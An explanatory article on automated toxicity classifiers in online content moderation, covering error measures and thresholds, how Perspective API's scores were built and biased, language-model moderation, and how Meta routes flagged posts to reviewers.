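# Automated toxicity classifiers in content moderation: rare abuse, threshold choices and the evidence on whether filtering reduces abuse

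## What happens when software judges a post

Websites that let people publish comments, photographs or videos usually have rules about what may appear, and the larger ones enforce those rules partly with software. The main part of this software is a classifier, a model that takes a post and returns a score, or a yes or no, on whether the post breaks a rule. The platform picks a cut-off and removes, hides or sends to a human reviewer any post that scores above it. When such a system is used against insults, threats and hate speech, one question is how many mistakes it makes, both in taking down harmless posts and in leaving abusive ones up. Another is whether there is less abuse afterwards.

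Platforms automate moderation because of the volume of posts. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms must file a record each time they restrict a post, an account or an advertisement. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630.27 million such records from eight platforms for July to December 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Abuse accounts for only part of that figure, which covers every kind of rule, including those on spam and nudity. The figure excludes posts that a classifier scored and left alone, and it probably undercounts restrictions too, since YouTube, LinkedIn and Snapchat each listed far more actions in their half-yearly reports than they filed as individual records. Still, at one minute per decision, 3.4 million decisions would fill an eight-hour day for about 7,000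 people, not counting the time needed to find the posts. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's rulings on Facebook and Instagram. Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged platforms to treat their new automation as temporary. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a July 2026 post on the group's Deeplinks blog, calls it "a permanent feature".

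### The path of one comment

Suppose a local newspaper posts a story about a new bus lane, and a reader comments, "Only an idiot would defend this, and you're the biggest one here." Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes what usually happens next. For the report, the British communications regulator spent two years talking to six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

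The platform first compares each new post with databases of known forbidden material and blocks any match. This catches copies of known images and videos, especially child sexual abuse material, but not a newly written insult. Within seconds, just before or after the comment is published, a classifier trained on examples labelled by people gives it a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83. A higher score means that the comment is more likely to be judged abusive.

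The platform now compares the score with one or more thresholds, the levels above which it acts. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate speech classifiers where posts with moderately high scores go to a human reviewer and only those with very high scores are removed automatically. If the platform has set those two levels at 0.70 and 0.95, the bus lane comment joins a queue for human review. The platform would have removed the comment before anyone at the company had read it if the score had been 0.97, and would have done nothing at 0.40 unless another user reported it.

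The comment normally stays visible while it waits for review, though the platform may demote it, showing it less often or further down the page. The wait can be long. Meta has disclosed that it orders its queue by how likely a post is to break a rule, how fast it is spreading and how much harm it could do, and a quarrel about buses ranks low on speed and harm. Using scores to decide what reviewers look at first, while leaving the decision to them, is called triage. The queue never really empties, because, as Ofcom points out, reviewers who finished all the high-confidence cases could turn to a larger pool of less certain ones, and then to a larger pool still.

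Eventually a moderator looks at the comment and deletes it or leaves it up. Deletion may lead to a penalty for the author, such as a temporary ban on posting. The author can usually appeal, and a further review may restore the comment.

Services vary this sequence. Many delete spam automatically, and some widened automatic removal early in the pandemic, when they had fewer moderators. Reddit and Discord rely on volunteer moderators. Lego Life, an app for children, is unusual in having people check everything before it appears.

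### What counts as abuse

Whether the bus lane comment is a violation depends on the rule, and the names for such rules overlap badly.

The comment is toxic by the definition in Perspective API's *How it Works*, which covers any comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective is a free scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, which will shut it down at the end of 2026 according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The tool also separately scores insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and other qualities.

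The comment attacks defenders of bus lanes, so it is not hate speech, which requires an attack on people for a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, for instance, covers direct attacks on people for their race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Because the policy protects people rather than concepts or institutions, it covers a post that calls the followers of a religion idiots but in most circumstances not one that calls the religion itself idiotic.

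Harassment concerns how someone treats a particular person. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy mentions threats, the release of personal information and unwanted malicious contact, and it allows harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals. If our commenter sent the same line to the same neighbour every morning for a month, each message would be a mild insult, but together they would be harassment. A classifier that scores comments one at a time can't detect this repetition. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that bullying is harder to detect automatically because it is so personal, and that the company also relies on user reports.

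"Violating content", which Ofcom calls "violative content", is content that breaks a service's rules. It includes spam and, on many services, nudity, and it need not be illegal or even harmful. Much toxic language breaks no rule, and the bus lane comment may well be an example.

Researchers have not agreed on terms either. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats offensive language as the broadest term, abusive language as narrower because it implies intent, and hate speech as a part of both. Definitions also vary between datasets, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) quotes an earlier finding that datasets "provide their own flavor of hate speech". For example, one dataset definition compared in *Define Your Terms* (2024) excludes historical denial, blasphemy and defamation from hate speech. Meta's policy prohibits Holocaust denial, so the same post could count as a correct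 removal on Facebook and a wrongful one in a test that used that dataset. A fall in toxicity scores is therefore weak evidence of a fall in hate speech, and a fall in violations may only mean that the platform has relaxed its rules.

### Four outcomes

Once someone has decided which comments break a rule, a classifier's yes-or-no result for each comment has four possible outcomes. In the invented example below, a classifier has scored 1,000 comments, and the platform flags every comment that scores above 0.70. The example has a far higher share of abuse than a large platform would have, to keep the numbers easy to read.

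| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abusive** | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Not abusive** | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence*, also called the base rate, is the share of all posts that are abusive, which here is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Platforms often publish a figure they call prevalence that is instead the share of views that go to abusive posts. The two can differ widely, because a few abusive posts may have a large audience or many may have none.

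*Recall* is the share of abusive comments that the classifier flagged, 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged comments that were abusive, 80 of 125, or 64%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flagged, 45 of 900, or 5%. People often confuse this rate with the share of flagged comments that were harmless, which is 45 of 125, or 36%. The 5% is the relevant figure for a user worried about losing a harmless comment, while a moderator working through the queue will find that 36% of the flagged comments are harmless.

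The *threshold* determines which of the two columns each comment falls into. Raising it to 0.90 might leave only 50 abusive and 10 harmless comments flagged. Precision would then rise to 83% and recall would drop to 50%, but prevalence would not change, because the comments are the same. Mark Zuckerberg was announcing a higher threshold when he said in January 2025 that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali).

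Accuracy, the share of all judgments that were correct, sounds the most reassuring of these figures but deserves the most suspicion. In the table it is 93.5%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 90%. Kayyali warns that a company could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean accuracy, precision or recall. These measures differ widely in the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, which Trujillo and colleagues collected. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation, so by its own figures the software missed nearly half of what it should have caught. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015 on users' content. Its recall may be so low because of what it counted. Under EU rules, platforms report these figures for automatically removed content, and YouTube has said that for most categories its classifiers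 only pass a post to a moderator.

Two cases in the Oversight Board's paper show these errors in single posts. In Brazil, a nudity classifier produced a false positive when it removed an Instagram picture about the symptoms of breast cancer. The picture had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese, and Meta's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. In Poland, Meta's automated systems produced a false negative when they missed a reference to suicide in a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta left the post up, and the Board later overruled that decision.

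### Abuse removed, abuse seen and abuse written

All the figures so far measure how well a classifier sorts existing comments. They don't measure whether people go on to write fewer abusive comments, or how many people read the abuse. These quantities can change independently.

If users of a site write 100 abusive comments a day and 50 people read each one, abuse gets 5,000 views a day. A filter with 80% recall that deletes comments before anyone reads them removes 80 and cuts the views to 1,000. If the same filter takes a day to act, and all 50 people have read each comment by then, it still removes 80 comments but the views stay at 5,000. If the site instead demotes the 80 flagged comments so that only five people see each one, views fall to 1,400 without any removals. In all three cases, users still write 100 abusive comments a day.

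If people who had been writing 100 abusive comments a day cut back to 60, a filter that catches 80% of them would remove 48 a day instead of 80. Anyone watching only the count of removals could not tell this success from a filter that had started missing more abuse. A rising count is just as ambiguous. Pinterest reported that nobody had viewed 65% of the pins it took down for harassment and criticism in late 2022, so a large number of removals can correspond to very little abuse that anyone saw.

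Ofcom describes moderation as processes for limiting how much forbidden content people view, and several companies now treat their estimate of such views as their main measure of success. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) also requires a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that go to illegal or forbidden content, separate from figures on the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removal. Its reporting templates have no field for whether users write less abuse than they otherwise would.

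The same score can serve any of the three aims, as Perspective API's suggested uses show. Giving commenters feedback might change what they write. Helping moderators review comments affects what they remove. Letting readers filter out toxic comments changes what those readers see but leaves the comments in place for everyone else.

Removing comments could plausibly reduce later abuse or increase it. Someone whose comment disappears may learn the rule, come back angrier, or take the quarrel to another site. People who see less abuse may be less likely to join in. A platform's records show what an author wrote after a deletion, but not what the same author would have written had the comment stayed up. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who posted similar comments that the platform happened to leave alone.

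## From human labels to a toxicity score

The bus lane comment's score of 0.83 is an estimate that 83% of human raters would call it toxic. The model makes this estimate after training on such raters' judgments of a large number of comments. The developers decide which comments the raters see, what to ask about them and how to combine the answers, and each decision affects the score. Perspective is a useful example because Jigsaw has published more about it than most companies publish about their classifiers.

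### Collecting the labels

Perspective grew out of Jigsaw's work with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) started with 63 million comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages, written between 2004 and 2015. They wanted to find personal attacks but couldn't pay people to read every comment, so they took a sample.

A random sample contained too few attacks to train a model on. Of 37,611 comments, only 0.9%, or about 340, were attacks. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. This raised the share of attacks in the whole set to 11.7%, so attacks are far more common in the training data than in ordinary discussion.

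At least ten crowd workers then answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" for each comment. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They dropped workers who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right.

Ten raters' answers can be turned into a label by majority vote or by recording the share who call the comment an attack. A majority vote gives the same label to a comment that seven of ten raters call an attack and one that all ten do, while the share records the first as 0.7 and the second as 1. Wulczyn and colleagues trained models both ways, and the shares worked better. With their best design, using shares raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the share of raters who saw an attack from 0.59 to 0.68. The model even became slightly better at predicting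 the majority's view, with its AUC rising from 0.959 to 0.966. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for wrong scores. If a share *y* of the raters said yes and the model's score is *s*, the penalty is

−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)].

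For a comment that seven in ten raters called an attack, the penalty is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.93 at 0.95. The penalty is lowest when the score *s* equals *y*, the share of raters who called the comment an attack, so the model minimizes it by predicting that share, even when the majority's view is obvious.

Jigsaw later applied similar methods to news sites. Civil Comments, a commenting platform, left behind about 1.8 million comments when it closed in 2017. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had raters follow Perspective's guidelines and label these comments "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". In the public version of the data, each comment's toxicity is the proportion of annotators who labelled it toxic, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis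 Causes Bias in Regression* (2023).

By the end of 2021 the model had become much larger. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version first trained to fill in missing passages in unlabelled text, including 4.6 billion comments and messages. It was then trained to detect toxicity using 38 million labelled records, most in English and some translated. It processes text as individual bytes, without a fixed vocabulary, so spellings like "1d10t" are less likely to evade detection. Jigsaw deployed it for ten new languages in December 2021.

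### What a score of 0.8 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. The training labels are also proportions. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that a comment gets the label 0.6 if 6 out of 10 raters called it toxic.

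The score reflects how many raters would call a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is. If all ten raters find "What a moronic article" rude, its label is 1.0. If only five notice the threat in "Nice house, I drove past it last night", its label is 0.5, although most people would rather receive the first comment. Perspective has a separate attribute called Severe Toxicity, but a platform can't use the main score to determine which of two comments will do more harm.

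A score of 0.8 does not reliably mean that 8 out of 10 people would call a comment toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw adjusts the model's raw output to behave like one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that Jigsaw made this adjustment on a set of comments that was half toxic, so the published score matches neither the agreement among raters nor the frequency of abuse on any real site. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues found that among tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 election, a score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that most of their five annotators would call the tweet toxic. The safest reading is that Perspective learned to predict agreement among raters, but that a given score can correspond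 to quite different levels of agreement on different sites.

Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity also differed from the instructions it gave its raters. The definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that under the instructions either was enough. The raters and the model usually judged a comment without the conversation around it. In research that Jigsaw lists on its site, showing raters the conversation changed a significant number of their labels, but giving classifiers the same context didn't improve them.

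### A written policy and a verdict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can judge posts without anyone first collecting labels for the purpose. The operator gives the model a rule and a post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They gave the models definitions of "hate speech" and "not hate" and limited each reply to A or B. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, downloadable models made for moderation, also take the policy as part of their input.

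Perspective gives the bus lane comment the same score on every site. A language model might label it a violation under a policy against insulting other commenters but not under one that covers only threats and slurs, and the site can switch between these policies by editing a paragraph. Jigsaw would have to get new labels and retrain Perspective to change what it detects.

A verdict doesn't show how contested a case is. A comment that 55% of readers would condemn and one that 99% would condemn may both be labelled "violation". Some systems also report the probability the model assigned to its answer, but this measures its confidence in one reading of the policy and need not match the share of readers who would condemn the comment. A verdict also depends on the exact wording of the policy in the prompt. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues complain that operators track changes to these prompts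 no more carefully than companies tracked changes to their older models.

Some services fall between the two types. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, returns scores, but for a list of thirteen categories that the customer can't change.

### Accuracy when the raters disagree

People disagree about toxicity more than a single label suggests. Vidgen and colleagues had five annotators label the same 1,000 tweets. All five had spent at least six weeks labelling hateful content for other projects, yet one called 12 tweets toxic and another called 103 toxic. In a larger survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, and those who had been harassed rated comments differently from those who had not.

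Accuracy tests usually hide disagreement among raters. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, gives the example of a comment that three raters consider harmless and two consider hateful. The majority vote makes the label "harmless", and a classifier that gives the same label is counted as correct. On a test made up only of such comments, a classifier that always matched the majority would be 100% accurate but would agree with an individual rater only 60% of the time. No classifier could agree more often, because any single label contradicts at least two of the five raters.

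The survey describes disagreement deconvolution, a method Gordon and colleagues published in 2021 that accounts for disagreement between annotators when estimating how well a classifier performs. It is a useful correction to laboratory results such as the AUC of 0.966 above. In a more modest comparison, Wulczyn and colleagues found that their classifier predicted the views of a group of raters about as well as the pooled judgment of three other crowd workers did.

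*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) presents a model that estimates both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. It measures disagreement by how close the average answer is to 0.5, where half say toxic and half say harmless. A platform could use the disagreement estimate to send contested comments to human reviewers and automate the rest.

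Predicting what share of raters will call a comment toxic doesn't settle whose opinions should count. A label of 0.8 means that 80% of the raters the developers happened to hire called the comment toxic, and Jigsaw's own research found that raters' identities had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity.

### Identity terms and dialect

Fortune (2017) reported that Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. A slide from a Jigsaw talk, posted on the site of the data conference Data Council, lists a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today."

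Classifiers learn to associate the word "gay" with toxicity from what people write online. In the Civil Comments data, raters judged 8.0% of all comments toxic but 28.4% of those that mentioned gay people. Giving higher toxicity scores to comments that contain the word therefore reduces a model's errors in training, but it also penalises gay people for describing themselves.

In 2018 Lucas Dixon and other researchers at Jigsaw proposed testing classifiers by putting identity terms into template sentences that were plainly toxic or plainly harmless. As a remedy, they added harmless comments containing the affected terms to the training data. Borkan and colleagues used 77,000 such sentences, with 50 terms, to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one trained with this remedy. They measured how often a harmless sentence containing a given term correctly scored lower than a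 toxic sentence without it. For "homosexual" the figure rose from 43%, which is worse than guessing, to 91%, and for "gay" from 57% to 84%.

The remedy helped less with real comments. Scores for short comments improved for most groups, but not for those for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, such as black and Asian people. When Borkan and colleagues included long comments, the remedy made little difference. The newer model that Lees and colleagues describe handled most terms well across twelve languages, but it scored harmless sentences containing Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" as high as toxic ones or higher.

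Dialect bias is harder to fix because it is already in the labels. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of white-aligned English. If raters misread the dialect, a model that predicts their labels perfectly will reproduce their errors.

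*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with ratings from different groups of annotators. On posts in African American English, the scores followed white annotators' ratings slightly more closely than Black annotators' ratings, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On posts attacking Black people, the correlation between the scores and ratings of racism was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. Neither correlation is strong, but the comparison suggests that Perspective underestimated anti-Black abuse in much the same way as the annotators with more racist beliefs did.

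Rebalancing the training data hasn't solved this. Researchers at the Allen Institute found that even models treated with the best available methods disproportionately flagged text from Black people, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*.

### Mistaking the victim for the attacker

People who describe racism often have to repeat racist language. On one neighbourhood-based social network, five widely used moderation algorithms, including large language models that were recent in 2024, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had suffered. Human users did the same. Human reviewers may therefore repeat the algorithms' error, especially if they decide quickly and see only the post.

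A similar problem affects people who quote abuse to answer it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. The sentence "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions a hateful claim without making it. Gligorić and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell the difference, using hateful statements that were each paired with a rebuttal written by experts. A perfect classifier would flag every statement and none of the rebuttals.

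Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies as hateful, give or take about 7.5 percentage points because the sample was small, and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better, flagging 9% of the replies and missing 20% of the statements. Its errors still varied by target group, and it flagged 12% of replies defending Jews but about 1% of those defending women.

The researchers then changed GPT-4's instructions to explain the distinction, give examples and ask the model to reason step by step. The share of replies it flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. This large improvement required no new training. But Gligorić and colleagues warn that some abusers may learn to present their abuse as quotation.

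Better labels could have helped earlier systems handle reported or quoted attacks. In 2016, Wulczyn and colleagues gave crowd workers a form with an option to mark an attack as "being reported or quoted", but didn't use that answer to train their classifier.

### Five commercial services compared

Many sites buy a moderation service from a technology company because they can't build their own. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five of these services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The table gives their results on two of the four datasets they used. Civil Comments contains mostly open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has more implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, irony or insinuation and often contains no slur. Both sets were half abusive and half harmless.

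| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: abusive missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: abusive missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

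Every service missed more abuse in the second set than in the first, and OpenAI and Perspective missed more than half of the abuse in the second. Google's service caught nearly all the open abuse, but only by flagging most of the harmless comments too. In another dataset, ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

Perspective's good result on Civil Comments is somewhat weaker evidence of its accuracy because raters labelled those comments under Jigsaw's own guidelines. On ToxiGen, where a language model wrote many of the statements, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC there was 0.83, so it still ranked hateful statements above harmless ones fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements.

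All these services may have changed since 2024, and the language models available at the end of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4. Errors from misreading a comment, such as missing irony or mistaking a quotation for an attack, have probably become rarer, and clear instructions reduce them further. There is less reason to expect a drop in errors that come from the labels, because a more capable model trained on the same raters' labels will reproduce their view of African American English more faithfully. The older tools also remain in use. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

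### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and by 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, including some from the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media. It was free, covered 18 languages and returned a number that anyone could put in a spreadsheet. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman says in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to check how toxic their language models' output was.

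Jigsaw says it is shutting down Perspective after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool. Websites can switch to a different classifier, but researchers can't replace the Perspective scores in papers they have already published.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it against other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

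Their most serious complaint concerns updates. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving users version numbers or a full list of changes, and said its announcement group couldn't cover every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring a collection of about 100,000 text fragments that researchers use to provoke language models into toxic replies. When the collection came out in 2020, 21,744 of the fragments scored above 0.5 on Perspective. In February 2023, only 11,676 did.

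Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public ranking then about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same text, with lower places meaning more toxicity. The main toxicity figure for a method of making models less toxic, published only months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

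The same drift could distort the results of a moderation study. If researchers scored a forum's comments in 2020, introduced a filter and scored the new comments in 2023, they might find half as much toxicity even if people wrote as before. They can avoid this by scoring all the comments at the same time, or by comparing them with a similar group's comments scored on the same dates. Readers should check which method a study used before relying on it.

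Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also describe a circularity in language model research, in which developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and then to grade the models trained on the rest. If this filtering wrongly removed harmless comments by gay people or speakers of African American English, Perspective's later grades could not reveal the loss. The group has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, as a fixed record for comparison with older work. It has also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the annotation guidelines. Unless Jigsaw does so, nobody will be able to run Perspective on old or new datasets after December.

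## How platforms turn scores into actions

A site that replaces Perspective with another classifier can keep most of the system around it. That system determines which posts get a score, what happens at each score, who checks the result and how the author can object. Each step can introduce errors that no test of the classifier would reveal. Facebook's system is a well-documented example because Meta's engineers have published papers on it and EU law requires the company to report figures.

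### Copies of known posts

Facebook limits how quickly an account can post, which helps to stop bots, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). It also checks text, links, images, audio and video against known forbidden material, and catches nearly identical copies as well as exact ones. Meta stores known images and videos in what it calls Media Matching Service banks. Some banks hold permitted material so that the software takes no action against copies of it.

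Matching fails when the bank contains errors. If an entry is missing, for example, copies of that content get through. Meta added a faked nude image resembling an American public figure to its bank after press reports about it, but added one resembling an Indian public figure only after the Oversight Board asked why it hadn't.

A mistaken entry in a bank of banned images leads software to remove harmless posts. A human reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to such a bank, and the software then removed it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. The Oversight Board thought this success rate should have prompted Meta to check the bank, but Meta left the cartoon there until the Board took up the case. Until then, a successful appeal restored only that user's post, and the software could still remove the cartoon when other people shared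 it.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, but theirs are more scattered. Suppose 10,000 people share a harmless political cartoon, and each reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly removing a copy they check. If reviewers judge every copy separately, they remove about 200. If one reviewer judges the cartoon once and software applies the verdict to every copy, there is a 2% chance that all 10,000 copies disappear and a 98% chance that none do. Both systems wrongly remove 200 copies on average, but the second can remove the cartoon from the whole platform through a single mistake.

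A software bug can also repeat one mistake many times. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### Classifiers and user reports

Classifiers score the posts that match nothing in the banks. A large platform runs several, because a model trained to find nudity won't detect threats. Each extra classifier can catch more violations, but it can also flag more harmless posts. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless posts, and their mistakes were unrelated, 4.9% of harmless posts would be flagged by at least one.

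The scores are also hard to compare, since 0.8 from a harassment classifier and 0.8 from a nudity classifier may correspond to quite different probabilities. *Bandits for Online Calibration*, a 2022 paper by Avadhanula and colleagues, addresses this problem at Meta. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta combines the output of various models into one score and keeps recalibrating that score with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which choices work best by making them and observing the results. The bandit chooses which posts to send to a reviewer and learns from the reviewer's verdicts, so the score can adapt to new trends. But the method assumes that reviewers judge a post's severity correctly. If they regularly mistook a dialect for abuse, the system would learn to send them more posts in that dialect.

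Posts reach reviewers through user reports as well as classifier flags. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook researchers, describes how each report or flag creates a "job" for a reviewer. Two users who report the same post create two jobs, and a report about a whole page may create a job for each of several posts on it.

Many reports lead to no action. Under EU law, users can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, including copyright infringement and defamation. Facebook received 653,888 such notices in the first half of 2025, and about 19% led it to remove or block content. "Trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved to report illegal content, had more success with hate speech: 60 of their 79 notices led to removal. However, Meta left another 339 flagger reports out of its breakdown because of a technical problem,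 and none of those led to action.

Platforms often publish a proactive rate, which is the share of content they acted on that they found before any user reported it. TikTok's was 99.1% in the last quarter of 2025, according to IT-Online. The rate leaves out abuse that nobody found. If a platform had 1,000 abusive posts and removed 99 on its own and one after a user's report, its proactive rate would be 99% and its recall would be 10%.

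### Which post a reviewer sees first

Facebook's reviewers once worked through reports in the order they arrived. By 2020, software instead ranked posts for review by how likely they were to break the rules, how widely they were spreading and how harmful they were, according to *How We Review Content* by King and Gotimer, two Facebook directors.

The software sorts jobs into queues by language, region, type of content and suspected violation. When a reviewer becomes free, it picks a queue that suits the reviewer's skills and hands over the job with the highest "review value". Makhijani and colleagues describe this value as the rate of bad experiences prevented relative to the cost of the review. It depends on the predicted number of views, the severity of the violation and the time a review takes. A simplified version that also includes the likelihood of a violation would be

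value per minute = score × severity × expected further views ÷ minutes of review.

The formula would rank three invented posts as follows, with severity on a scale from 1 to 5 and the score treated as a probability.

| Post | Score | Severity | Expected further views | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur in an abandoned thread | 0.94 | 3 | 10 | 0.25 | 113 |
| The bus lane insult | 0.83 | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 332 |
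| Possible threat in a popular thread | 0.40 | 5 | 5,000 | 2 | 5,000 |

Sorting by score puts the slur first and the possible threat last, while sorting by value per minute puts the possible threat first, even though it is probably harmless. The order also changes while posts wait, so the software has to keep updating its predictions. For example, once the possible threat has only 100 views left, its value falls to 100 and it drops to last place.

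When a platform ranks posts for review by predicted audience, a bad prediction can leave a post near the bottom of the queue just before it spreads. Ranking by audience also works less well for harassment than for public hate speech, because a threat sent to one person can harm them even if nobody else reads it.

Waiting times depend heavily on staffing. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas raised their workload from 1,601 to 1,653 of the 1,660 hours available. This 3% increase lengthened the average time to a decision from about three minutes to 22, because reviewers with almost no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell.

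The reviewer then clears the post, acts on it or passes it to someone else. In some regions, Facebook's review tool can highlight slurs and show definitions of certain words. This probably helps reviewers who don't know a term, but it also draws their attention to the words that mislead classifiers when someone quotes abuse.

### From a warning to a ban

The mildest action is a warning before publication. Meta now warns people when its software detects a possible violation in something they are about to publish. More than 100 million posts and comments triggered these warnings over 12 weeks in 2023, including 17 million under the bullying and harassment policy. The Oversight Board had earlier recommended that Meta tell users when a single word or phrase was the problem, so that they could change it and repost. It made the recommendation when it overturned the removal of a comment in Russia,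 in which a supporter of Alexei Navalny, the late opposition leader, called another user a "cowardly bot".

A platform can demote a post after publication, but Facebook rarely does this for abuse. In the EU in the first half of 2025, it removed 923,388 items for hateful conduct and demoted 48,115. For bullying and harassment, it removed about 1.36 million and demoted 2,119. Most of its demotions concerned misinformation.

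Platforms can also hide a comment from other readers or put a warning screen over a post. Facebook has used separate thresholds for hiding and deleting comments. These milder measures can also be mistakes. Meta restored a video of hostages taken by Hamas on 7 October 2023, but added a warning screen, restricted it to adults and stopped recommending it to other users. Meta's Oversight Board questioned whether such limits were justified on posts meant to draw attention to human rights abuses. It also objected that platforms demote some posts without explanation, which can leave authors unaware of the demotion and unable to contest it.

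Sending flagged posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically can prevent some errors. After the breast cancer case, Instagram improved its software's recognition of text and other context in such pictures. As a result, over 30 days in early 2023, human reviewers received 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed.

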